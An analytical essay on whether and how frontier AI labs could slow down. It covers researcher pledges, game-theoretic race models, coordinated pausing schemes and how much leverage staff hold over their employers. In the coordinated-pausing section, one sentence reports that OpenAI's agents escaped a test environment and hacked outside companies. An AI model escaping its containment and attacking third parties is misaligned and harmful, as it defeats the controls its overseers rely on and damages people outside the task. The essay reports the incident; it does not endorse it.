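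Foreign researchers have the most to fear, and there are many of them. By one estimate cited in the proposal, about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers could choose the mildest form of the pledge, which is to come to work and do only safety research, but an employer could treat that as refusing to do the job. A fund for lost wages and legal fees would lower some people's thresholds for joining, but it could do little for someone who loses their job and has 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

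Another problem is that signers give up nothing until the pledge takes effect. Someone who is sure it never will can sign without asking whether they would stop. The higher N is, the safer it feels to sign and the weaker a signature is as evidence of resolve. Secrecy does remove one common reason for insincere signing, which is to impress colleagues. The signatures would probably be better evidence of resolve than those on an ordinary open letter, but weaker evidence than taking a month of unpaid leave.

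Employees of AI companies have shown that they will join a campaign that has a known membership target. Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push* quotes a Meta worker who was organising colleagues in 2026 and believed that 500 members would be enough to win union recognition. A few weeks in, the campaign had "a good number of sign ups". But joining a union doesn't commit anyone to stop work, and it offers members help with ordinary problems in the meantime.

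### Backing out at the trigger

When the pledge takes effect, the 60 researchers in the example must decide again, this time with their pay at stake. If nine back out, the other 51 each still have 50 companions, so the walkout continues. If a tenth backs out, everyone left has only 49 companions, fewer than any of them wanted, and the whole group may go back to work.

Organisers could guard against defections by setting the trigger higher than the number people say they need, but any such margin makes the walkout less likely to start. With a trigger of 60 signatures, the walkout would survive nine defections but would never begin if only 59 people signed.

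The proposal would allow people to revoke a pledge, especially if they leave the lab. That seems fair, because few people know what they will be able to afford next year. But the running totals are meant to warn signers that the trigger is close so they can plan, and the same warning gives nervous signers a chance to withdraw just before the pledge takes effect. Requiring a month's notice to withdraw might help. Nobody could force signers to stop work, so the main penalty for breaking the pledge would be that colleagues could see their names on the list.

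### The Chinese labs

Because the pledge needs N signers at every lab, any one lab can block it. If each of the five American labs on the list had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance of triggering the pledge would be about a third. Adding two Chinese labs with a 20 percent chance each would cut it to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but requiring every lab to take part is clearly very demanding.

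The proposal's author acknowledges that researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face more government scrutiny than their American counterparts and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and that they have fewer precedents for this kind of protest. The author also asks whether Western researchers would take part without them. Many might refuse, for the same reason that, according to Axios, no single lab feels able to slow down alone. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs they trusted least, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leaders. If that is right, the leading labs might keep their lead if they alone paused for a month or two, but they would lose it if they paused for a year.

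Staff at the leading labs could therefore begin with a smaller pledge, covering their own employers and a short K. It would slow AI less, but it would be much more likely to be triggered, and it would test whether signers keep their word.

### What an untriggered pledge would reveal

According to the proposal, the pledge would be useful even if it failed. If hardly anyone signed, governments would have evidence that they can't rely on the industry's researchers to restrain it. If many signed but the pledge was never triggered, the public would at least know how many people were willing to make a sacrifice.

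A low total could mean that researchers aren't worried, or that they are worried but distrust the website, fear for their visas, think a pause would be useless or have never heard of the pledge. Comparing labs would help to separate these explanations, since hundreds of signers at five labs and none at two would suggest a local obstacle rather than general indifference. But the proposal disguises the labs, so outsiders couldn't tell where the obstacle was. The survey planned as the first step would be more informative, because it would ask people why they wouldn't sign.

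A low public total could also do harm. If the website showed 12 signatures after six months, everyone would know that everyone else had seen how few people signed. Researchers who had been wondering whether to join might give up, and executives could cite the number as proof that their staff were content. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the total secret until it passed some minimum, perhaps half of N, but until then signers would not know whether anyone else had joined.

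## When does competition defeat a shared wish to slow down?

Even if staff or a worried chief scientist convinces a lab that it ought to slow down, its managers must still decide whether to do so while rivals continue. In a simple model of that decision, the lab gains v by racing ahead, racing adds p to the probability of catastrophe, and the lab would lose L in a catastrophe. The expected loss from racing is p times L, so the lab races if v is greater than pL. If v is 10 and L is 100, it races as long as it thinks racing adds less than 10 percentage points of risk.

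That tipping belief is v divided by L. An executive who considers catastrophe 100 times as bad as winning is good should stop racing when the added risk reaches 1 percent. Another executive, who expects the company to go bankrupt if it falls behind, might consider catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good. That executive should race until the added risk reaches 50 percent. The two could agree about the risk and still make opposite decisions.

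### How stronger concern changes the game

Now suppose that two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. A lab that races alone gains 10, and the lab it overtakes loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. To keep things simple, the added risk is the same whether one lab races or both do, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If both labs put the added risk at 5 percent, each expects to lose 5 from it whenever anyone races. In each cell, Lab A's result comes first:

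| Added risk of 5% | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, −15 | −5, −5 |

Lab A does better by racing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if B slows, and −5 instead of −15 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get −5, although each would get 0 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that the other lab would also prefer a slower pace doesn't help either of them.

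If both labs put the added risk at 20 percent, the results change:

| Added risk of 20% | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| Lab A races | −10, −30 | −20, −20 |

Lab A still does better by racing if B races, but it now does better by slowing if B slows. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Neither lab has to act against its own interests to keep an agreement, but each has to trust the other to keep it.

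Stronger concern also reduces how much trust they need. With these payoffs, Lab A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will slow is greater than v divided by pL. If the added risk is 12 percent, A has to be 83 percent sure that B will slow. The required confidence falls to 50 percent when the added risk is 20 percent, and to 20 percent when the added risk is 50 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same switch in a model of two countries. If one country accelerates while the other is careful, its chance of being first rises from one half to 1 − x, where x is the careful country's remaining chance. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and c is the harm that accelerating does to both countries through shared risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater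 than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and x is 25 percent, the switch happens when c is 20. Making second place more valuable would lower that threshold.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to real people. In its calculation, mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given risk estimates at least that high. But the calculation assumes that nothing bad happens if nobody builds the technology. The estimates are also of the total risk from AI, and executives may think that their own company's racing adds little to it.

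### Three labs that disagree

Abraham and colleagues assume both sides assess the risk the same way, but real labs don't. Suppose Lab A thinks racing adds 20 percentage points of risk, Lab B thinks 15 and Lab C thinks 5. With v at 10 and L at 100, A and B would prefer to hold back if everyone did. C expects to lose only 5 from the added risk, so it races.

A and B can no longer choose a world in which nobody races. If C has already created most of the danger, and A and B think joining in would add only 3 points to it, each expects to lose 3 points by joining and 10 by staying out. They race too because C, the least worried competitor, is already racing, even though both believe the race is a terrible idea.

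In this example, doubling Lab A's concern to 40 percent would achieve nothing, but raising Lab C's from 5 to 11 percent could stop all three labs. A campaign could therefore raise researchers' average concern without slowing any lab, if concern rose only in labs that were already worried.

C has this power only if it is close enough to threaten the others. The result also depends on A's belief that joining would add only 3 points of risk. If A thought it would add 12, it would stay out and accept being overtaken. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a claim about how much risk one more competitor adds, and a lab that wants to race has a motive to underestimate that risk.

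*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme version of this problem. A catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it, so the loss counts equally against deploying and waiting. In the model, making the catastrophe worse therefore deters no one. It even widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the conditions in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the prize for winning would remain.

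This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared risk makes cooperation stable. Tan explains that Abraham's group models the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Both results appear in the 20 percent table, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this by citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models suggested that advances can spread to rivals. If a lead is short-lived, v is smaller and racing is less attractive.

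### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current labs' rivalry. In it, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

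A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if none could do better by changing its choice alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

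| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, as most people would expect. Less predictably, knowledge of the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that discovers it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

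It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking large risks to catch up.

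### What changes when labs can respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, but real labs watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to capture this with two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm advances beyond what is safe, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

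At low risk, the firms can't sustain a permanent safe pace. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing flat out isn't, because a leading firm would gain by pausing briefly even if its rival never did.

The boundaries depend on how fast safety research moves. Let g be its speed as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which progress raises a firm's own profit, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the range is 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale of risk. If it moves at nine-tenths of top speed, the range is 0.1 to 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to sustain pacing, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less progress.

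In this model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide a new AI system until release can abandon the agreed pace and build a lead before its rival finds out. If the delay is six months and the agreed pace is half of top speed, that firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased systems would help.

Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous, but the teams in their model could respond to it only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use information to detect cheating and retaliate. Information can therefore encourage a race when it shows who is ahead, but it can also prevent one by showing that everyone is keeping to an agreement. The same inspection might reveal both, so it would be sensible for inspectors to confirm compliance without publishing a ranking. However,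 Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much competition might matter in one scenario. It begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field:

| Scenario | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
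| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, best common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

In this model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from each lab's wish to win the market, and the rest from its counting only its own share of the danger it creates. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Safety requirements without a speed limit also lose some of their effect, because they lead the labs to race faster. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent would lower the risk only from 75 to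 54 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at that speed, so the table can't show how dangerous AI is. The comparisons between rows are more useful, but they depend on safety research making progress during the delay. Without that progress, labs in Gan's model wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

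Racing may also increase p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people away from that research. If they are right, a lab that estimates p from today's conditions will underestimate it, because the lab's own racing will increase p.

### Is AI an arms race?

Katja Grace had made the case against the arms-race picture in 2022, with three games between two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons takes 10 from the other. In what Grace calls a suicide race, building destroys everything if anyone does it. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything and otherwise works like the arms race. These are one player's expected results:

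| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race, while in the third game each player should do what the other does. Grace made up the numbers in these games and claims only that it is far from obvious which one AI resembles.

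She also built a model in which it is best to go as slowly as possible, even against a rival who puts everything into speed. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a player who works only on safety has no chance of winning. Going slowly is still best because the rival gets half the benefit of that player's safety work, and making the likely winner safer does more good than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the rival using the research, which Grace acknowledges people doubt. If the rival does use it, a worried lab that can't stop a race could still do some good by publishing its safety methods.

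If AI resembles the suicide race, restraint requires no sacrifice. Grace thinks spreading good information might then be enough to stop most people from building it.

Others think restraint would collapse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that any arms-control agreement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because breaking out and winning would be so tempting. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country that loses the race to superintelligence can't retaliate the way a country attacked with nuclear weapons can. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is well over 50 percent.

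According to the post's reply, Ash's threshold is right only if winning is as good as doom is bad, and the amount a lab would lose by being overtaken doesn't affect whether mutual restraint is stable. That is correct, but the size of that loss does affect whether a lab would be willing to start holding back. In the 20 percent table, if Lab A lost 30 instead of 10 by being overtaken, it would have to be 75 percent sure that Lab B would hold back too, instead of 50 percent. Ash's worry is therefore a good argument for verification but a weaker one for giving up on agreements.

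Decision-makers may also ignore catastrophe when they compare their options. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone always becomes less secure by this measure, but only because the formula has no term for losing control of AI. Some governments may think this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

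### What would make cooperation easier?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield studied the same problem among companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). As *The AI Risk Spectrum* summarises it, each company cuts safety to keep up, and all end up with less than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

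- The companies trust one another to cooperate.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that defects alone gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last four conditions each concern one kind of outcome in the payoff tables, and trust is the confidence Lab A needs in Lab B. Researchers' warnings mostly affect the last condition, by convincing companies that a race would be disastrous. The third and fourth may be easier to change by contract. Tan suggests that the winner could share the prize, which would make coming second less bad, and that developers could be liable for harm, which would make unsafe deployment less profitable.

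### Pausing when a model fails a test

A general slowdown requires labs to agree about a danger that none of them has seen. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed waiting for evidence instead. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
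2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. They pause their own similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
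5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get labs to pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, or hire one auditor who tests all their models and can notify the other labs. A government could also require the whole process by law. The versions that rely on agreement between companies would have to comply with antitrust law.

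In the example with three labs, a failed test could give Lab C, the least worried, a reason to raise its estimate above 10 percent, which A and B couldn't do by repeating their opinions. People who are sceptical about existential risk also give up less under the scheme, since they don't have to stop anything unless a test finds a danger. In an expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

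Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest decisions open. They don't say how dangerous a capability must be, or how similar another lab's model must be, before that lab has to stop. Labs would probably argue about both in the middle of a crisis, when each knew which answer would suit it. A lab might also avoid running a test that could halt its own work, which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders the power to investigate. A lab that announces a failed test also reveals to rivals how capable its model is, which is the kind of information that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

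In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. That resembles the second step, but under the full scheme rivals with similar models would also have had to stop.

### Investors, open-weight developers and China

Even if every leading American lab wanted to slow down, investors could make that difficult. According to Axios, about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of Americans' wealth depends on the same shares. If one lab slows down alone, investors can move their money to a rival. If the labs slow down together, investors have fewer alternatives, and those who own shares in several labs lose little when the labs stop taking customers from each other. Investors would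 still lose money if revenue came too late to pay for the data centres, so they would probably accept a delay of a few months much more readily than one of several years.

Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, which makes a pause harder to enforce because they can't take a model back. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participating developers not to release frontier models this way.

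By contrast, Gan concludes that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the best common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's result depends on the leaders sharing everything, so a trailing company that releases its own models wouldn't produce the same effect.

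Competition with China is the most common reason people give for not slowing down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They want a global halt, so they have no obvious reason to make an American pause look futile, but their estimate is rough.

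How long the leaders can slow down before losing their lead depends on how much they slow down. If they stop and the followers continue at full speed, a six-month lead lasts six months. If the leaders work at half speed, it lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed, two years. Leaders who wanted to keep a two-month lead could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight. They might have somewhat longer if the followers depend on copying them, since there would be less to copy.

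A six-month lead is long enough to investigate a model that has failed a test, but short for solving a hard research problem. It is too short to cover the delays in Gan's scenario. With a 12-month delay, the American labs would finish after 30 months, while a Chinese lab that began six months behind and took the usual 18 months would finish after 24.

Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that the country in front may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises their conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but only under conditions that may not exist today. If the temptation is greatest for the country behind, an agreement has to offer it something, such as access to the benefits of AI or a guarantee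 that the leader won't secretly extend its lead during the pause.

Grace thinks Americans too often treat China as a fixed obstacle. She argues that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Countries with very different cultures have also shown similar caution about technologies such as human cloning. Her argument is strongest if Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI themselves. If they don't, China is in the same position as Lab C, and worried Americans have to change its estimate of the risk or its reward for racing.

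Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in a couple of years unless other countries joined. They think governments could verify a pause because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. But better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, so the agreement they propose would also restrict some AI research.

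## How much power do researchers have over the companies that employ them?

Researchers look for better algorithms, which let a lab do more with the same chips. This is the main reason to think they have leverage, meaning that staff can change an employer's decision by withholding their work or threatening to. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the company's own models support his claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, but they scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gain came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which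 a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds.

But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The company owns that computing power, and if its staff walk out, it keeps its chips, its existing models and whatever methods they have written down.

### A small pool of people

Few people can do frontier research, and the labs compete hard for them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies offering them enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. In one month, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic. Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, so a lab has good reason to keep its researchers happy even if it could eventually replace them.

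At Google DeepMind's London office, 1,200 employees will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that managers worry so much about losing people that the company has had no layoffs in years. Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" in opposing the union. But management disputes what the union could negotiate over, arguing that the law covers holiday pay and hours but not which projects staff work on. If DeepMind is right, the union could win the vote and still have no formal say over a dangerous model.

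Most technology workers have less bargaining power than frontier AI researchers. In the Jacobin interview *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the industry, say workers' position began to weaken in 2022. Higher interest rates made employers less generous, and many companies began laying people off, including AI ethics teams. An engineer who could once have found another job within weeks now has to be more careful. Frontier researchers have so far escaped this, but they could also lose their bargaining power quickly.

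Competition for staff also gives researchers more power over their employer than over the field. A researcher who threatens to leave one frontier lab for another might win a concession, because her employer fears losing staff to a rival. But if she leaves, the rival gains her skills, so AI development as a whole may hardly slow down.

### Shares, visas and silence

Much of a researcher's pay can come as shares that vest over several years, and people who leave early forfeit the unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of shares that will vest evenly over the next three years. Resigning today would cost her the full $3 million, while a month of unpaid leave would cost her a month's salary and perhaps $83,000 in shares. This difference is one reason to expect more support for a short strike than for mass resignation.

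Her shares also give her a reason to want the campaign to fail. If a slowdown took 10 percent off the company's value, she would lose $300,000 even if she never missed a day of work. Unlike a strike for higher pay, this one would make her poorer if it succeeded.

High pay could eventually make researchers more independent, since someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign. But Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, so many may be waiting for money they can't yet spend. A financial adviser to wealthy technology workers told Axios that even people with a lot of equity often worry about their luck running out, so researchers may not feel free to leave once they are rich.

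Foreign staff may also have to find a new visa sponsor, which would be easier if they were moving to another AI company than if they planned to stop building AI. Some contracts restrict what people can say after leaving. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such agreements. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit terms allowed the company to cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign a similar promise. Terms like these make resignation less useful as a warning, because they limit what the people who know most can say.

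### How much would a walkout slow a lab?

In a toy model, a lab's research output is the square root of the product of its research labour and its computing power. If 10 percent of the researchers leave and computing power stays the same, output falls by about 5 percent. If half leave, it falls by about 29 percent.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. This formula gives labour slightly more weight, so the same departures would reduce output by about 6 and 32 percent.

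If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a project that would have taken a year takes about three weeks longer when 10 percent of them leave, and five months longer when half do. Suppose researchers threaten to leave unless the company delays a dangerous model by three months. A company that cared only about speed would refuse if 10 percent made the threat, but agree if half did. Small walkouts may therefore win small concessions, such as a few more weeks of testing, but not larger ones.

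The company could also replace people with chips. In the model, a lab that loses 10 percent of its researchers can make up for it with 11 percent more computing power, but a lab that loses half would have to double its computing power. A growing lab might easily add 11 percent, but doubling would be expensive and might take too long.

In the model, all researchers are interchangeable, which leaves out much of their power. Twenty people who keep a large training run going could do far more damage by leaving than twenty chosen at random. The model also has everyone who stays working as usual, though they might spend months working out what their former colleagues were doing. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the technology changes so fast that new recruits would struggle to catch up. But the model also leaves out replacements, which would weaken a walkout. If 10 percent of researchers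 leave and the lab fills half the vacancies with equally capable people, it loses only 5 percent of its research staff.

A walkout might not stop the products that earn money either. The New York Times technology staff's union held a well-organised strike on Election Day, when the newspaper most needed its website, but did not disrupt operations. JS Tan and Redwine take this as evidence that technology workers often don't know where they have leverage. Liguori thinks AI companies are more vulnerable because systems such as Gemini and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. She may be right, but the newspaper's staff presumably thought something similar about its website. Stopping research would take longer to hurt a lab, although investors funding the next model might react before it was late.

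Executives can slow research much more directly than staff can. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their proposal with a lab that spends 64 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable, and suggest a limit of 15 percent. In the toy model, that cut would reduce research output by about half, as much as if 77 percent of the researchers left. Staff who could persuade executives to make this cut would slow research far more than they could by leaving in any plausible number.

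### When AI does more of the research

Researchers have less leverage if AI systems can do their work. If AI already supplies 80 percent of a lab's research labour and can fully substitute for people, a walkout by 10 percent of the people removes only 2 percent of the labour, and output falls by about 1 percent. These are the losses in the toy model for larger walkouts and different shares of AI labour:

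| People who leave | People do all the research | AI supplies half the labour | AI supplies 80% of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 29% | 11% |

In the last column, losing every researcher would add only about six weeks to a year-long project. A company that cared only about speed would let them all leave rather than accept a three-month delay.

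AI probably doesn't supply 80 percent of research labour yet. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, but research also involves choosing which experiments to run, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to try next.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most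 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The toy model gives a rough estimate of AI's share of the labour from METR's figure. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Output grows with the square root of labour, so that would take 3.24 times as much labour (1.8 squared). If people did all the research before, they would now supply about 31 percent of the labour and AI the other 69 percent. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive, and that AI's share of the acceleration was therefore below half. AI would then supply at most about 56 percent of the labour, and a 10 percent walkout would reduce output by at least 2.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent on METR's estimate.

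All these figures assume that AI works like extra researchers who stay when people leave. AI may instead make each person more productive. If every researcher directs a team of AI agents that can't do much without direction, a 10 percent walkout also idles 10 percent of the agents, and output falls by 5 percent, just as it did before AI helped. The absolute loss is larger because each person now does more. The effect of automation on leverage therefore depends much less on how much code AI writes than on whether it could keep the research going if people left.

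Some researchers already expect to lose bargaining power. They told Axios that they think time is running out to earn a premium for their expertise, because AI may come to do more of the work of developing new models. DeepMind staff gave Steinhorn the same reason for unionising now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable. Neither article shows how many researchers share this view. A researcher who expects to be replaceable in three years might organise her colleagues while the company still needs them, or she might keep quiet and earn as much as possible.

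How long researchers will keep their leverage may soon become an urgent question at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which it says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra thinks it already has. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research and development AI performs. Employees could use that number to judge how long their leverage will last, especially if it distinguished work AI did alone from work people directed.

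### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Almost all the staff of a frontier lab once threatened to leave together. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, resigned in support of Altman the same day. By the end of 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board held out at first, but on 22 November Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

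The threat was believable because Microsoft had already hired Altman and offered to employ the whole team. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reports that the chief executive of Salesforce was also looking for recruits. In the toy model, losing 97 percent of its staff would have reduced OpenAI's research output by about 83 percent. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, their research would have moved with them to another company with plenty of chips. A threat to stop building AI would have to come from people willing to turn down such jobs.

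Most signers also had money at stake, and they wanted the same outcome as the company's investors. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that they now expected the sale to fail or bring in less. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, and understood that a venture-capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. Fortune (2023) reported that some investors were considering legal action against the board.

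DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft because they considered it slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money by moving. Signing the letter carried little risk if the board gave in, and the more people signed, the less likely they were to have to leave. Some signatures may also have been insincere, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

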